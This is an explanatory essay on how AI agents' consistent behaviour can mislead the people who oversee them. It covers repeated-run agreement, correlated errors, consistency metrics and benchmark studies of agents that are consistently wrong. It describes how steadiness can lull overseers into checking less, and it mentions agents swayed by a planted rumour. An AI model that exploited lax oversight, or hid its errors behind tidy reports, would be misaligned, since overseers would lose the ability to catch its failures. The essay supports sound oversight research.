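# Consistency versus correctness in the oversight of AI agents

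## What consistency, correctness and vigilance mean when a person oversees an agent

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as searching, editing files or running commands. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from the developer of the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. That person is the overseer, who checks the agent's work and steps in when it fails. Overseers have other things to do, and an agent that works in the same orderly way every day gives them few reasons to look closely, even though its work can still be wrong. Whether people check less because an agent is steady, and whether that does any damage, are empirical questions. Answering them requires distinguishing between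 words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

### A thousand requests

Suppose a company's support agent handles 1,000 routine requests in a month to change addresses, merge duplicate accounts or tidy up old entries. It handles each one the same way, opening the account, making the change and writing a short closing note. It gets 997 right. In one of the three errors, it types a new address into the wrong field, and in another it sends a confirmation twice. In the third, it merges two accounts that belong to different people and permanently deletes one customer's records, but its closing note looks like the other 999.

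Correctness is whether the result does what the task required, judged by a standard independent of the agent. Here, 99.7% of results are correct. The standard has to be independent because the agent also wrote the closing notes, and a tidy note is no evidence that the right account remained.

Consistency is how similar an agent's actions or results are when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. The month's work does not measure this, because no request ran twice. The overseer has only seen the agent handle similar requests in similar ways. Suppose an engineer copies the system and runs the request that led to the deleted records five more times. The agent might delete the records every time, because it misreads a certain kind of duplicate, or it might delete them only once. The overseer cannot tell which from the month's record, but the difference matters in practice. *Towards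 a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that each succeed 60% of the time. An agent that always succeeds on the same tasks and always fails on the rest is far easier to manage than one with a 60% chance on every task, because engineers can identify the tasks it fails and keep the agent from attempting them. The paper's measure of outcome consistency therefore gives the highest score to an agent that fails a task on every run.

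Predictability is how well the overseer can anticipate what the agent will do. In the example, the overseer could have predicted the order of the steps and almost the exact wording of the note, but would have been wrong about the only thing that mattered. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to describe whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Severity is how much harm a failure does, as distinct from how often it happens. If the two small errors cost $10 each and the lost records cost $50,000, the month's errors cost $50,020. An agent that made fifty $10 errors would score only 95% on correctness, but its errors would cost $500, about a hundredth as much. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents with the same 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared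 drive and has also overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory has long distinguished reliability, which means getting the same reading under the same conditions, from validity, which means measuring what the reading is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid. Someone who weighs 70 kg gets a reading of 72 kg every time. In general, a reading is the sum of the true value, a constant error and a random error. Averaging many readings shrinks the random error but leaves the constant error unchanged. This scale has no random error, so repeated weighings would not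 reveal that it is two kilograms off, but weighing one object of known weight would.

An instrument must be repeatable to be valid, because a scale that reads anywhere from 65 to 75 for the same weight cannot be right each time. Likewise, wild variation between runs is a good reason to distrust an agent.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) applies the terms consistency and correctness to coding agents. Mehta gave four models 50 real software bugs, with five runs per bug, and ran each project's own tests on the patches they submitted. The agent using GPT-5, a model from 2025, submitted a patch on all 250 runs, and 44% of the patches worked. On 19 of the 50 bugs, it submitted a patch all five times and none passed. Mehta calls this silent semantic failure, meaning that every run ends in a plausible patch, none of the patches works, and no crash or empty result alerts anyone. An operator who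 checks only whether runs finish or resemble one another would think the system was working.

Engineers use "reliability" more broadly, and the two usages can contradict each other. In the classical engineering definition, reliability is the chance that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time in stated conditions. A scale's job is to give the right weight, so an engineer would call the two-kilogram scale defective, while a psychologist who designs tests would call it perfectly reliable. Rabanser and colleagues think the classical definition does not yet fit agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what range of demands an agent will meet, or which operating conditions the guarantee should cover. They use "reliability" as an umbrella term for four properties: consistency, robustness (holding up when wording changes or tools break), predictability and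 safety. A vendor who calls an agent reliable could therefore mean that it behaves consistently, that it seldom fails, or that its failures are mild.

### Why the same request can come out differently

Agents are not machines that stamp out identical parts. A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a score to every possible next token. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. If z_i is the score of candidate i, its probability is

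p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the "temperature", is a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support agent that handles a refund dispute and has four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request. At a temperature of 1, their respective scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Over 1,000 identical requests, the agent would deny about 19 at this step. It would deny about one at a temperature of 0.5 and about 79 at a temperature of 2. This random choice matters more in an agent than in a chatbot, where it might change only the phrasing. An agent that denies the request never looks up the order, and all its later actions follow from the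 denial.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the top-scoring token, does not remove the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, reports that a Qwen model given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a token's score, and the server changes that order depending on how many other people's requests it is processing. When two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference can decide which one the software takes.

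Both answers are true because Queens is part of New York City, so the answers were inconsistent but neither was wrong. When the team installed software that kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 texts came out identical. This change does not make the texts more accurate. If the model's top-scoring token had been a false birthplace, all 1,000 texts would have included it.

Much of the remaining variation comes from outside the model. An agent's memory, the documents it retrieves, the database it queries and the web pages it reads may all have changed since the last run, so a request that looks identical to the overseer can reach the model with different context. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random draws does not stop a web page from changing.

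### What the overseer does

An overseer has three main ways to catch a failure: approving actions before the agent takes them, interrupting the agent while it works, and reviewing the result afterwards. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most at a single large technology company. The developers also described setting limits and drawing up plans with the agent before it started work. They talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely watched an agent in real time.

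The choice between these methods determines what harm an overseer can still prevent. In the thousand-request example, a person who read the merge command and refused it would have kept the records. A person who reviewed the finished request could only have discovered the loss, and might have missed it if the surviving account looked in order. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, starts from this difference. A command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code that the developer later inspects. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

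That result is also a reason not to count approvals as checks. Vigilance is sustained attention to signs of infrequent failure, and someone can click "approve" a thousand times without being vigilant. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop attending to repeated prompts, and its coding tool now also lets them approve a whole plan at the start. The measure closest to an overseer's purpose is the detection rate, the share of actual failures that the person notices. In the example, an overseer who noticed the misplaced address and the double confirmation but missed the deletion would have a detection rate of two in three, but would have prevented almost none of the harm.

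### Four links

The worry about steady agents is a chain of four claims:

1. Agents can be consistently wrong.
2. Consistency lowers checking.
3. Less checking lets failures through.
4. The reduction in checking goes further than the risk justifies.

People often assert the chain whole, and evidence for one claim gets borrowed to support another. Each can hold while the next one fails.

To test whether agents can be consistently wrong, researchers give an agent the same task several times and grade every run against an independent standard, as Mehta did with the projects' own tests. A few clear cases are enough to show that it happens. It is harder to measure how often it happens, and the estimates soon go out of date because most published tests used models from 2025 and early 2026 that stronger ones have since overtaken. Consistency is still some evidence of correctness. In *How Consistent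 Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which covers six models, correctness was 90.2% when agents chose the same tools in the same order from run to run and 61.2% when they did not.

Finding out whether consistency lowers checking requires studying people rather than testing agents. In most people's experience, an agent that behaves steadily has also been right, so an overseer who relaxes may be responding to the good record rather than the consistency. Separating the two takes an experiment that holds the number of failures fixed and varies only how steady the system appears. Laboratory studies of automation complacency, meaning monitoring an automated system less than a suitable standard requires, come closest to this design. Records of real use are more realistic but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude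 Code, and found that new users let the agent run with no manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That interpretation is reasonable, but experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, and the analysis did not count the errors they failed to notice.

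The claim that failures get through depends on that missing count. To compute a detection rate, someone has to know how many failures there were, which is why experimenters plant errors in AI work and see how many the participants find. Accident reports describe vivid cases but don't give the total number of failures. Interruptions are a poor substitute, because in Anthropic's sample only 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less checking may also do no harm, if the abandoned checks were perfunctory or if automated tests and backups catch the same errors. But the claim matters a good deal. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can still be a useful assistant because a human reviews its output before it takes effect, and this holds only as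 long as the human is really reviewing.

Claiming that people cut back too far on checking requires a standard for how much checking is enough, as well as observations of how much they do. Checking takes time, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed reasonably aimed for efficient oversight rather than perfect oversight. The relevant standard is trust calibration, the match between how much a person relies on a system and how much the system deserves it in that situation. Judging calibration requires statistics, to estimate how strongly a clean record counts as evidence about rare failures, and economic models, to weigh the effort of a check against the harm it would prevent. That harm is spread very unevenly across actions. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 agent actions and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. An overseer who could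 identify those in advance, read them closely and approve the rest unread would cut checking by 99%, and might be right to do so. If the overseer instead made the same cut evenly across all the actions, about 7,900 irreversible ones would go unread.

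## What agreement between repeated runs proves in theory

An overseer who doubts an agent's answer can run the task again and compare the results. This takes little effort and requires no independent standard of correctness. How strongly a match supports the answer depends on whether the second run could have avoided any mistake the first one made.

### Several copies of the same newspaper

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made the point in section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He describes a person who is unsure when a train leaves and checks by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that justification "consists in appealing to something independent", and that a mental picture cannot confirm a memory if the picture itself cannot be tested. He compares the person to someone who buys "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that its report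 is true.

A second copy of the same newspaper would reveal a smudged digit in the first, because smudges affect one copy at a time, but not a reporter's mistake, which was made before printing and appears in both. A rival newspaper would be a better check, unless both papers had printed the same agency report.

Wittgenstein argued against the idea of a language that only its speaker could understand, and philosophers still dispute whether his argument works. In *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, Garrett discusses an objection by Crispin Wright: someone who keeps a private diary of sensations might notice that three of them always come in a fixed order, and could then correct an entry that broke the pattern. So a single source can sometimes check itself by making different judgements that have to fit together. An agent does something similar when it totals a column of figures and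 then subtracts every item from the total to see whether the result is zero. Reading a request the same way five times doesn't provide this kind of check, because it only repeats one judgement, like buying more copies of the same newspaper to confirm a story.

### Witnesses who agree

Probability theory makes "independent" exact. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain car was at a warehouse, which is odds of 1 to 9. A witness reports seeing it, and this witness is three times as likely to make such a report if the car was there as if it wasn't. The report triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second, equally good witness multiplies the odds by

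P(second report | first report, car there) / P(second report | first report, car not there)

If the witnesses are independent, this factor is again 3, and the probability rises to 50%. If the second witness just repeats the first, the second report was certain whether or not the first was right, so the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 25%.

Huemer, in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, defines two witnesses as independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's assertion does not change the probability of the other's. Two honest people who saw the same car will usually agree, but they still count as independent because the car accounts for their agreement. A rumour that both had heard would make them dependent.

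By this test, some repeated runs are worth nothing at all. The 1,000 identical texts that Thinking Machines produced amount to a single report.

Philosophers use the term coherence for how well a set of reports fits together. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann write that coherence raises confidence in the reports, other things being equal, when the sources are independent and partially reliable. Olsson, in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, finds an emerging consensus that coherence cannot point to the truth unless the sources are both individually credible and collectively independent. The detective's calculation shows why credibility is needed. A witness who would report the car equally often whether or not it was there contributes a factor of 1, and a hundred such witnesses together still contribute only 1. Olsson also proves, as do Bovens and Hartmann, that no measure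 of coherence tracks truth in general, even with other things held equal. Those proofs are about reports with differing contents. Identical answers from repeated runs are a simpler case, but the conditions of credibility and independence still apply.

When the conditions hold, agreement can be very strong evidence, especially when the shared answer is one that nobody would reach by accident. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses to an unlikely event can be more convincing than several witnesses to a likely one. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, explains that two liars who have never met are very unlikely to invent the same strange story. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that even two testimonies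 that are worthless separately can support a claim together if they agree on incidental details.

By the same reasoning, agreement is stronger evidence of correctness when an agent's mistakes are scattered across many different answers. Suppose each run goes wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong runs must give the same wrong answer, so about one matching pair in 82 is wrong. If there are 100 equally likely wrong answers, only about one matching pair in 8,100 is wrong. A match on a specific result, such as a figure to the cent, is therefore much better evidence than a match on "yes", provided that no single wrong figure accounts for most of the errors.

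### Bias and variance

Statisticians call a constant error, like the bathroom scale's two kilograms, bias: the gap between the average answer over many runs and the true value. They measure random error by its variance, the average squared distance of the individual answers from their own average. If θ is the true value, b the bias and ε_i the random error on run i, then the answer on that run is

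X_i = θ + b + ε_i

and the average squared error of a single answer is b² plus the variance. For the average of k independent runs, it is b² plus the variance divided by k.

Suppose an agent estimates the cost of a shipment that will cost $1,000. Its estimates average $920, because it always omits an $80 import duty, and they have a standard deviation of $20. The average squared error is 6,400 + 400 = 6,800, so the typical error is about $82. Averaging 25 runs cuts the variance from 400 to 16, but the typical error only to about $80.

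Comparing the runs would not reveal the missing duty, because b cancels out of the difference between any two answers, X_i − X_j = ε_i − ε_j. An overseer who looked only at the 25 estimates would see an average near $920 with a standard error of $4, and might reasonably take the true cost to be within $10 of that. Repeated runs reveal only the variance, so the overseer would need an outside figure, such as last month's invoice, to find the bias.

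### A model with a shared misreading

Most agent tasks end in a right or wrong result rather than an estimate, but the same split applies. Suppose that with probability s the agent misreads the task, and every run then gives the same wrong answer. Otherwise each run slips independently with probability e, and no two slips produce the same answer. For two or more runs, a unanimous answer can then arise in only two ways: the agent misread the task, or it read the task properly and none of the k runs slipped. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is

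s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − e)^k)

If s = 0.07 and e = 0.1, the agent misreads 70 of 1,000 tasks. On a single run it also slips on 93 of the other 930, so 16.3% of its answers are wrong. With two runs, 753 of those 930 tasks produce matching right answers, and the 70 misread tasks produce matching wrong ones. Wrong answers therefore make up 70 of the 823 matches, or 8.5%, just over half the single-run error rate.

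A third run raises the error share slightly, to 9.4%, because all 70 misread tasks are still unanimous but only 678 of the others are. After ten runs, only 324 of the properly read tasks have had no slips, and 17.8% of unanimous answers are wrong, which is a higher error rate than that of a single run.

The error share can never go below 7%, because the 70 misread tasks always pass the test and there are only 1,000 tasks. It rises with more runs, even though the agent gets no worse, because requiring ten matching answers removes tasks on which the agent slipped even once but keeps every misread task. An overseer who took the most common of the ten answers would be right on nearly all of the other 930 tasks and wrong on the 70. In this model, nine matching answers and one different answer are better evidence of correctness than ten matching answers, because the agent always gives the same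 answer on a misread task.

The later rise depends on two assumptions that real tasks may not meet: all properly read tasks are equally prone to slips, and a misreading repeats perfectly. The table shows the effect of relaxing each in turn while keeping the single-run error at 16.3%.

| Matching runs | Wrong, original model | Wrong, if slips occur only on hard tasks | Wrong, if a misreading recurs on 80% of runs |
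|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 7.9% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 17.8% | 7.9% | 2.3% |

In the third column, the agent never slips on seven-eighths of the properly read tasks and slips 80% of the time on the remaining eighth. The hard tasks fall out of agreement almost at once while the easy ones stay in, so the rise disappears but the floor remains. In the last column, the floor disappears too. Misread tasks now fall out of agreement faster than properly read ones, so each further matching run makes it more likely that the agent read the task properly.

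How much we can trust agreement therefore depends mostly on s. If the agent misread only one task in 1,000 but still slipped on a tenth of runs, a single answer would be wrong 10.1% of the time, while two matching answers would be wrong 0.12% of the time, about one-eightieth as often. The 7% used here is only an illustration. Judging by Mehta's results for coding agents, the figure may be much higher for hard tasks, though the failed patches for a bug may not all have come from the same mistake.

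### Evidence that is too good to be true

The same pattern appears outside AI. In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues modelled a police line-up. Drawing on experiments with staged crimes, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that one line-up in 100 is badly run, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness then has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

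Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses, then falls to about 59% after ten and 52% after thirteen. Real witnesses miss a guilty person nearly half the time, so ten identifications in a row are much more likely to come from a biased line-up than from a fair one. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, under which a defendant whom every judge found guilty went free.

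Confidence would eventually recover as more witnesses agreed if those at a badly run line-up still picked the guilty somewhat more often than the innocent, because enough weak evidence becomes conclusive. It stays low only when the fault makes witnesses equally likely to pick the guilty and the innocent.

Gunn and colleagues also give an example with a floor and no later rise. Cryptographic software often has to check that a number is prime, and a standard test wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time. After k rounds the chance of error is at most 4^−k, so 64 rounds should bring it down to 2^−128. But a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in the computer's memory so that the test passes everything. The chance that this has happened within a month is about 2.6 × 10^−13, and with that fault included the chance of error is

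4^−k (1 − p_f) + p_f

where p_f is the probability of the fault. By the 21st round the error of the test itself is already smaller than p_f, and the remaining 43 rounds achieve next to nothing. What does help is memory that detects and corrects flipped bits, a different kind of check aimed at the fault that the rounds have in common.

### Majority votes

Taking the most common answer from several runs is a form of voting. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101.

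Correlated votes spoil this. The agent in the misreading model is right on 83.7% of single runs. If its errors were independent, the majority of 11 runs would be right 99.6% of the time. The shared misreading holds it at 93%, and a million runs would not improve on that. There is a general formula for the loss. If the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ, the average of k votes is only as steady as the average of

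k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the misreading model ρ is about 0.39, so ten runs are worth 2.2 independent runs, and no number of runs is worth more than 2.6.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the theorem's two premises, competence and independence, are in tension, and the misreading model is an example. Across all tasks together, the agent is competent (83.7%), but its runs are not independent. Within a single task, the runs are independent because whatever they share is fixed, but on 7% of tasks the agent is not competent, because every run is bound to be wrong. Defining independence task by task therefore still doesn't satisfy both premises, so the theorem's conclusion that huge groups are infallible does not follow.

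Using several agents instead of several runs of one agent helps only if the agents differ in ways that keep them from making the same mistakes. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found that agents drawing on a shared feed still accepted a planted rumour more than half the time under majority voting.

### Confidence follows consistency

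People appear to judge their own answers by whether they keep reaching the same ones, much as an overseer might judge an agent's. The psychologist Asher Koriat has tested this for decades. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) had 41 students answer 105 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers, and rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. After a short break, they answered all the questions again. Koriat had deliberately included misleading questions. A clear majority chose the right answer on 35 questions and the wrong answer on 13.

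The correlation between the students' confidence and their accuracy averaged +0.47, on a scale from −1 to 1, for questions that most people got right. For questions that most people got wrong, it averaged −0.24, so the students were surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. On both easy and misleading questions, students were more confident in answers they gave both times than in answers they later changed, with overall averages of 72.5% and 56.4%.

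The students' consistency was a weak guide to whether they were right. They repeated 89.8% of their answers on the questions that most people got right and 83.7% on the misleading ones, a difference of about six points. Their accuracy differed by about 55 points, from 77.8% on the former questions to 22.9% on the misleading ones.

In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, Koriat (2012) proposes that a person choosing between two options calls to mind a handful of considerations, picks the option most of them favour, and feels more confident the more the considerations agree. People draw on largely the same considerations, so a question that misleads one person tends to mislead others, and to mislead the same person again later. On this account, when an experimenter asks people how likely their answer is to be correct, their confidence actually estimates how likely they are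 to give the same answer next time. Koriat attributes part of people's overconfidence to this mismatch between reliability and validity.

The experiments have limits as evidence about oversight. They measured people's confidence in their own answers, not in a machine's, and the 2008 study observed consistency rather than manipulating it, so something else about a question could have driven both repetition and confidence. The reversal itself looks solid. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, assembled 16 experiments, 11 of them from his own laboratory, on subjects that included memory for sentences, the lengths of lines and geography, and found it in all of them. One question asked whether Toronto or Venice is further north. (It is Venice.)

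Koriat defends people's trust in consistency. Misleading questions are rare, and he notes that it is hard to assemble a large set of questions that most people get wrong. In one earlier experiment that he cites, people answered 52.9% of questions correctly when researchers had picked the questions informally, and 71.7% when the questions were a representative sample of their subject. In familiar surroundings, the answer people reach repeatedly is usually right, and they have learned from long experience to trust it. An overseer can make the same defence when an agent handles ordinary requests of a kind it usually gets right. The defence weakens as the share of ambiguous or misleading requests grows, and the overseer may not be able to tell from the answers, which can look about as steady as before.

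## How repeated-run tests measure consistency and how well it predicts correctness

The shared-misreading model assumed that an agent misreads 7% of its tasks the same way every time. For a real agent, someone has to measure that share by grading repeated runs. Researchers have devised several ways to turn those grades into a consistency score, and they reward quite different things.

### Succeeding every time

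Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds on a single try. τ-bench, a 2024 test of agents on simulated customer-service requests, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, that chance is p^k, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that solves a task nine times in ten has a pass@8 of nearly 100% and a pass^8 of 43%.

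*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 60% of τ-bench tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If the agent had a 60% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would have scored 0.6^8, or 1.7%, over eight attempts. If it had always solved the same 60% of tasks, its score would have stayed at 60%. The actual figure lies between the two, so the agent solved some tasks reliably and many others inconsistently.

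Testers cannot observe p directly. From n runs with c successes, they estimate pass^k as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

which is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds on five of six runs and k is 4. There are 15 ways to pick four runs, and five of them avoid the failure, so the estimate is 33%. A single bad run has taken the task from 100% to 33%, which is why estimates from a handful of runs are so noisy. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the exact sampling variance of this estimator, so testers can attach error bars to it.

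Pass^k measures dependable correctness rather than consistency. An agent that fails a task every time scores zero, and so does one that succeeds on three runs of six when k is 4. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which studies agents that place medical orders, points out that pass^k scores only end states, not how the agent reached them. It also notes that an earlier study that re-ran clinical tasks never compared the field values in the orders.

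### A perfect score for failing every time

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure consistency separately from capability. They run each task five times, take the share of successes p̂, and average

(2p̂ − 1)²

over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when success is a coin flip. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². (An early preprint stated the calculation incorrectly, so readers may come across another version.) The table sets this outcome consistency beside pass^3 for a single task.

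| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% |

In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, an agent using the model GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks of one kind on all three attempts. That would give it an outcome consistency of 1 on those tasks, the perfect score in the last row. Less extreme cases are common. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, an online table from the same project as the paper, lists one agent with 20.0% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.72, and another with 71.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.70. Their consistency scores alone would suggest that the two are about equally accurate.

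Outcome consistency also depends only on whether each run passes, so five different wrong answers count as perfectly consistent, even though an overseer who compared them would see that something was wrong. A five-run test also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent with an even chance of passing each run scores 0.2 on average rather than 0, because five random results sometimes come out nearly alike.

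The paper's other consistency measures can be computed without an answer key. Trajectory consistency compares the actions in each pair of runs, first by mix and then by order. If one run searches, reads, searches and writes, and another searches twice, reads and writes, the mix is identical and the pair scores 1 on mix. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, and each run has four steps, so the pair scores 0.5 on order. Resource consistency falls as cost, time and similar quantities vary more between runs. If cost were the only resource and its standard deviation were 40% of its average, the score would be e^(−0.4), or 0.67.

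Rabanser and colleagues measure what they call predictability by asking the agent to rate its confidence after each task and comparing the ratings with the results. The score is one minus the average squared gap between rating and result. They also report two components separately. Calibration is whether an agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time, and discrimination is whether its ratings are higher on successes than on failures. An agent that reports 80% on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help an overseer find the 20% it got wrong.

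### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

The tests covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench. The τ-bench set excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys.

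Accuracy rose considerably over those two years. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low even with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They chose a similar mix of actions from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests this may be because a larger model has more ways of solving a problem and does not always pick the same one.

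Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their average success rate. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. An overseer could therefore put more trust in a newer agent's estimate of how often it fails on GAIA, but would not learn much more about which answers to check.

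These results cover models up to the middle of 2026, with one software setup per benchmark. They also provide little evidence about whether consistent behaviour indicates correct work, because outcome consistency is computed from the grades, and an overseer who had the grades would not need consistency to judge correctness.

### Eight thousand runs

Mehta tested a signal that requires no grades, the variation in an agent's actions between runs. The experiment, first released in February 2026, used four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each model answered 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining facts from two paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a text or submit an answer.

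Mehta counted a question as consistent if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and as inconsistent if they followed four or more. In the table, a question is consistent-wrong if it is consistent and its most common answer is wrong. The last-column figures for GPT-5 and Gemini are calculated from Mehta's totals.

| Model | Accuracy, consistent questions | Accuracy, inconsistent questions | Consistent-wrong, share of all questions | Consistent-wrong, share of the model's errors |
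|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 10.0% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 9.0% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 9.0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 5.5% | 25% |

All four models were more accurate on questions they handled consistently (82–87%) than on those they handled inconsistently (41–65%). Claude was the most accurate and the most consistent, but most of the errors it made were consistent too. Llama's behaviour varied so much that three-quarters of its errors fell on questions where differences between runs gave at least some sign of a problem. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but there is reason to expect this pattern, because when an agent stops making erratic mistakes, only its consistent ones remain.

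Difficulty could explain much of the link, since a hard question may make an agent both vary its actions between runs and fail. To check, Mehta sorted the questions by the four models' average score. On the 132 easy questions, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent behavior shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5. It disappeared for Claude, which got more than 90% of easy questions right whether or not it was consistent. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, a weak −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for Claude. The adjustment may slightly overcorrect, because each model's own score is part of the difficulty measure. Even so, Mehta concludes that difficulty is the main confounder.

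On the 36 hard questions, three of the four models were less accurate when they behaved consistently than when they didn't. There were 61 cases of a model behaving consistently on a hard question, and the automatic grader marked the model's usual answer wrong in 52 of them. An annotator read those 52 and found that about 30% were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". In the remaining cases, about 36, the agent had settled on a wrong answer. Under a more forgiving rule that counts shared words, every model scored 9 to 16 points higher on consistent questions than on inconsistent ones.

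A faulty grader makes the same mistake on every run, so an agent that is consistently right looks the same as one that is consistently wrong. Errors in the τ-bench answer keys would have the same effect. Estimates of how often agents are consistently wrong therefore depend on accurate grading, and the choice of grading rule can change results substantially. Claude's accuracy on these questions was 81.5% under Mehta's main rule and 43.6% when the wording had to match exactly.

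In one small experiment, Mehta changed consistency directly by running 20 of the questions five times each at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero cut Claude's average number of action sequences per question from 1.7 to 1.0, so all five runs of each question took the same path. Its accuracy was 85% at both settings. Gemini went from 2.2 sequences to 1.0, and its accuracy stayed at 75%. The result is not universal, since the older GPT-4o gained nine percentage points in accuracy at temperature zero in a separate test, and 20 questions are too few to rule out small effects. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that lowering an agent's temperature has improved its judgement.

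### Agreement as a filter

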